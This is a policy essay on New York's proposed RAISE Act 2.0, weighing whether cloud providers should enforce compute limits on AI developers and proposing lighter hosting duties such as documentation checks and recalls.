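New York's legislature is considering a bill from October that would let a state office limit the computing power developers use for training and automated research, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). The attorney general could also ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in the state. The bill targets developers, but they rent much of their computing power, so officials would probably need cloud providers' records to enforce a limit.

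The most serious objection is that this would concentrate power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would police labs that they partly own and compete with. A cloud provider that can cut off a customer for breaking a safety rule could also use the rule as an excuse to cut off a competitor. The law could reduce this danger by having a regulator decide and giving the customer a quick appeal. The provider would only supply records and carry out the regulator's order.

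Privacy is a smaller problem if clouds report only customers' identities and total computing use, but even that information can reveal a company's plans. A competitor who learns of a sudden order for thousands of chips can infer that a new model is coming. Officials may also want more information over time, and the dispute over Fable's retention rules shows how strongly banks object when others can read their prompts.

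Limiting clouds to usage totals also limits what they can detect. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text, with roughly two operations per parameter. Producing a million fragments, enough for a long hacking session, therefore takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, less than a billionth of the 10²⁶ that defines a frontier model in New York. Usage totals easily reveal a frontier training run, but only someone who can examine the prompts could identify the hacker. Under a rule that protects privacy well, clouds will therefore catch little misuse of finished models.

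Customers could also move to escape strict rules. That would be fairly hard for a developer training a model, who can't easily replace tens of thousands of advanced chips while a few companies control most of the supply. But someone who wants to run one downloaded model needs far fewer chips and can use a small foreign cloud or buy the hardware. Strict hosting rules in one country might therefore drive honest customers away from its platforms while hardly slowing a determined attacker.

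A lighter duty would avoid much of this. The law could require a platform to confirm, before listing a model, that its developer has published the legally required safety documents, to state which tests the platform ran itself, and to remove the model promptly if a regulator recalls it. The EU already plans similar checks for distributors of high-risk systems. A platform could do all three without reading any prompts, and a developer who moved to another cloud in the same market would face the same rule.
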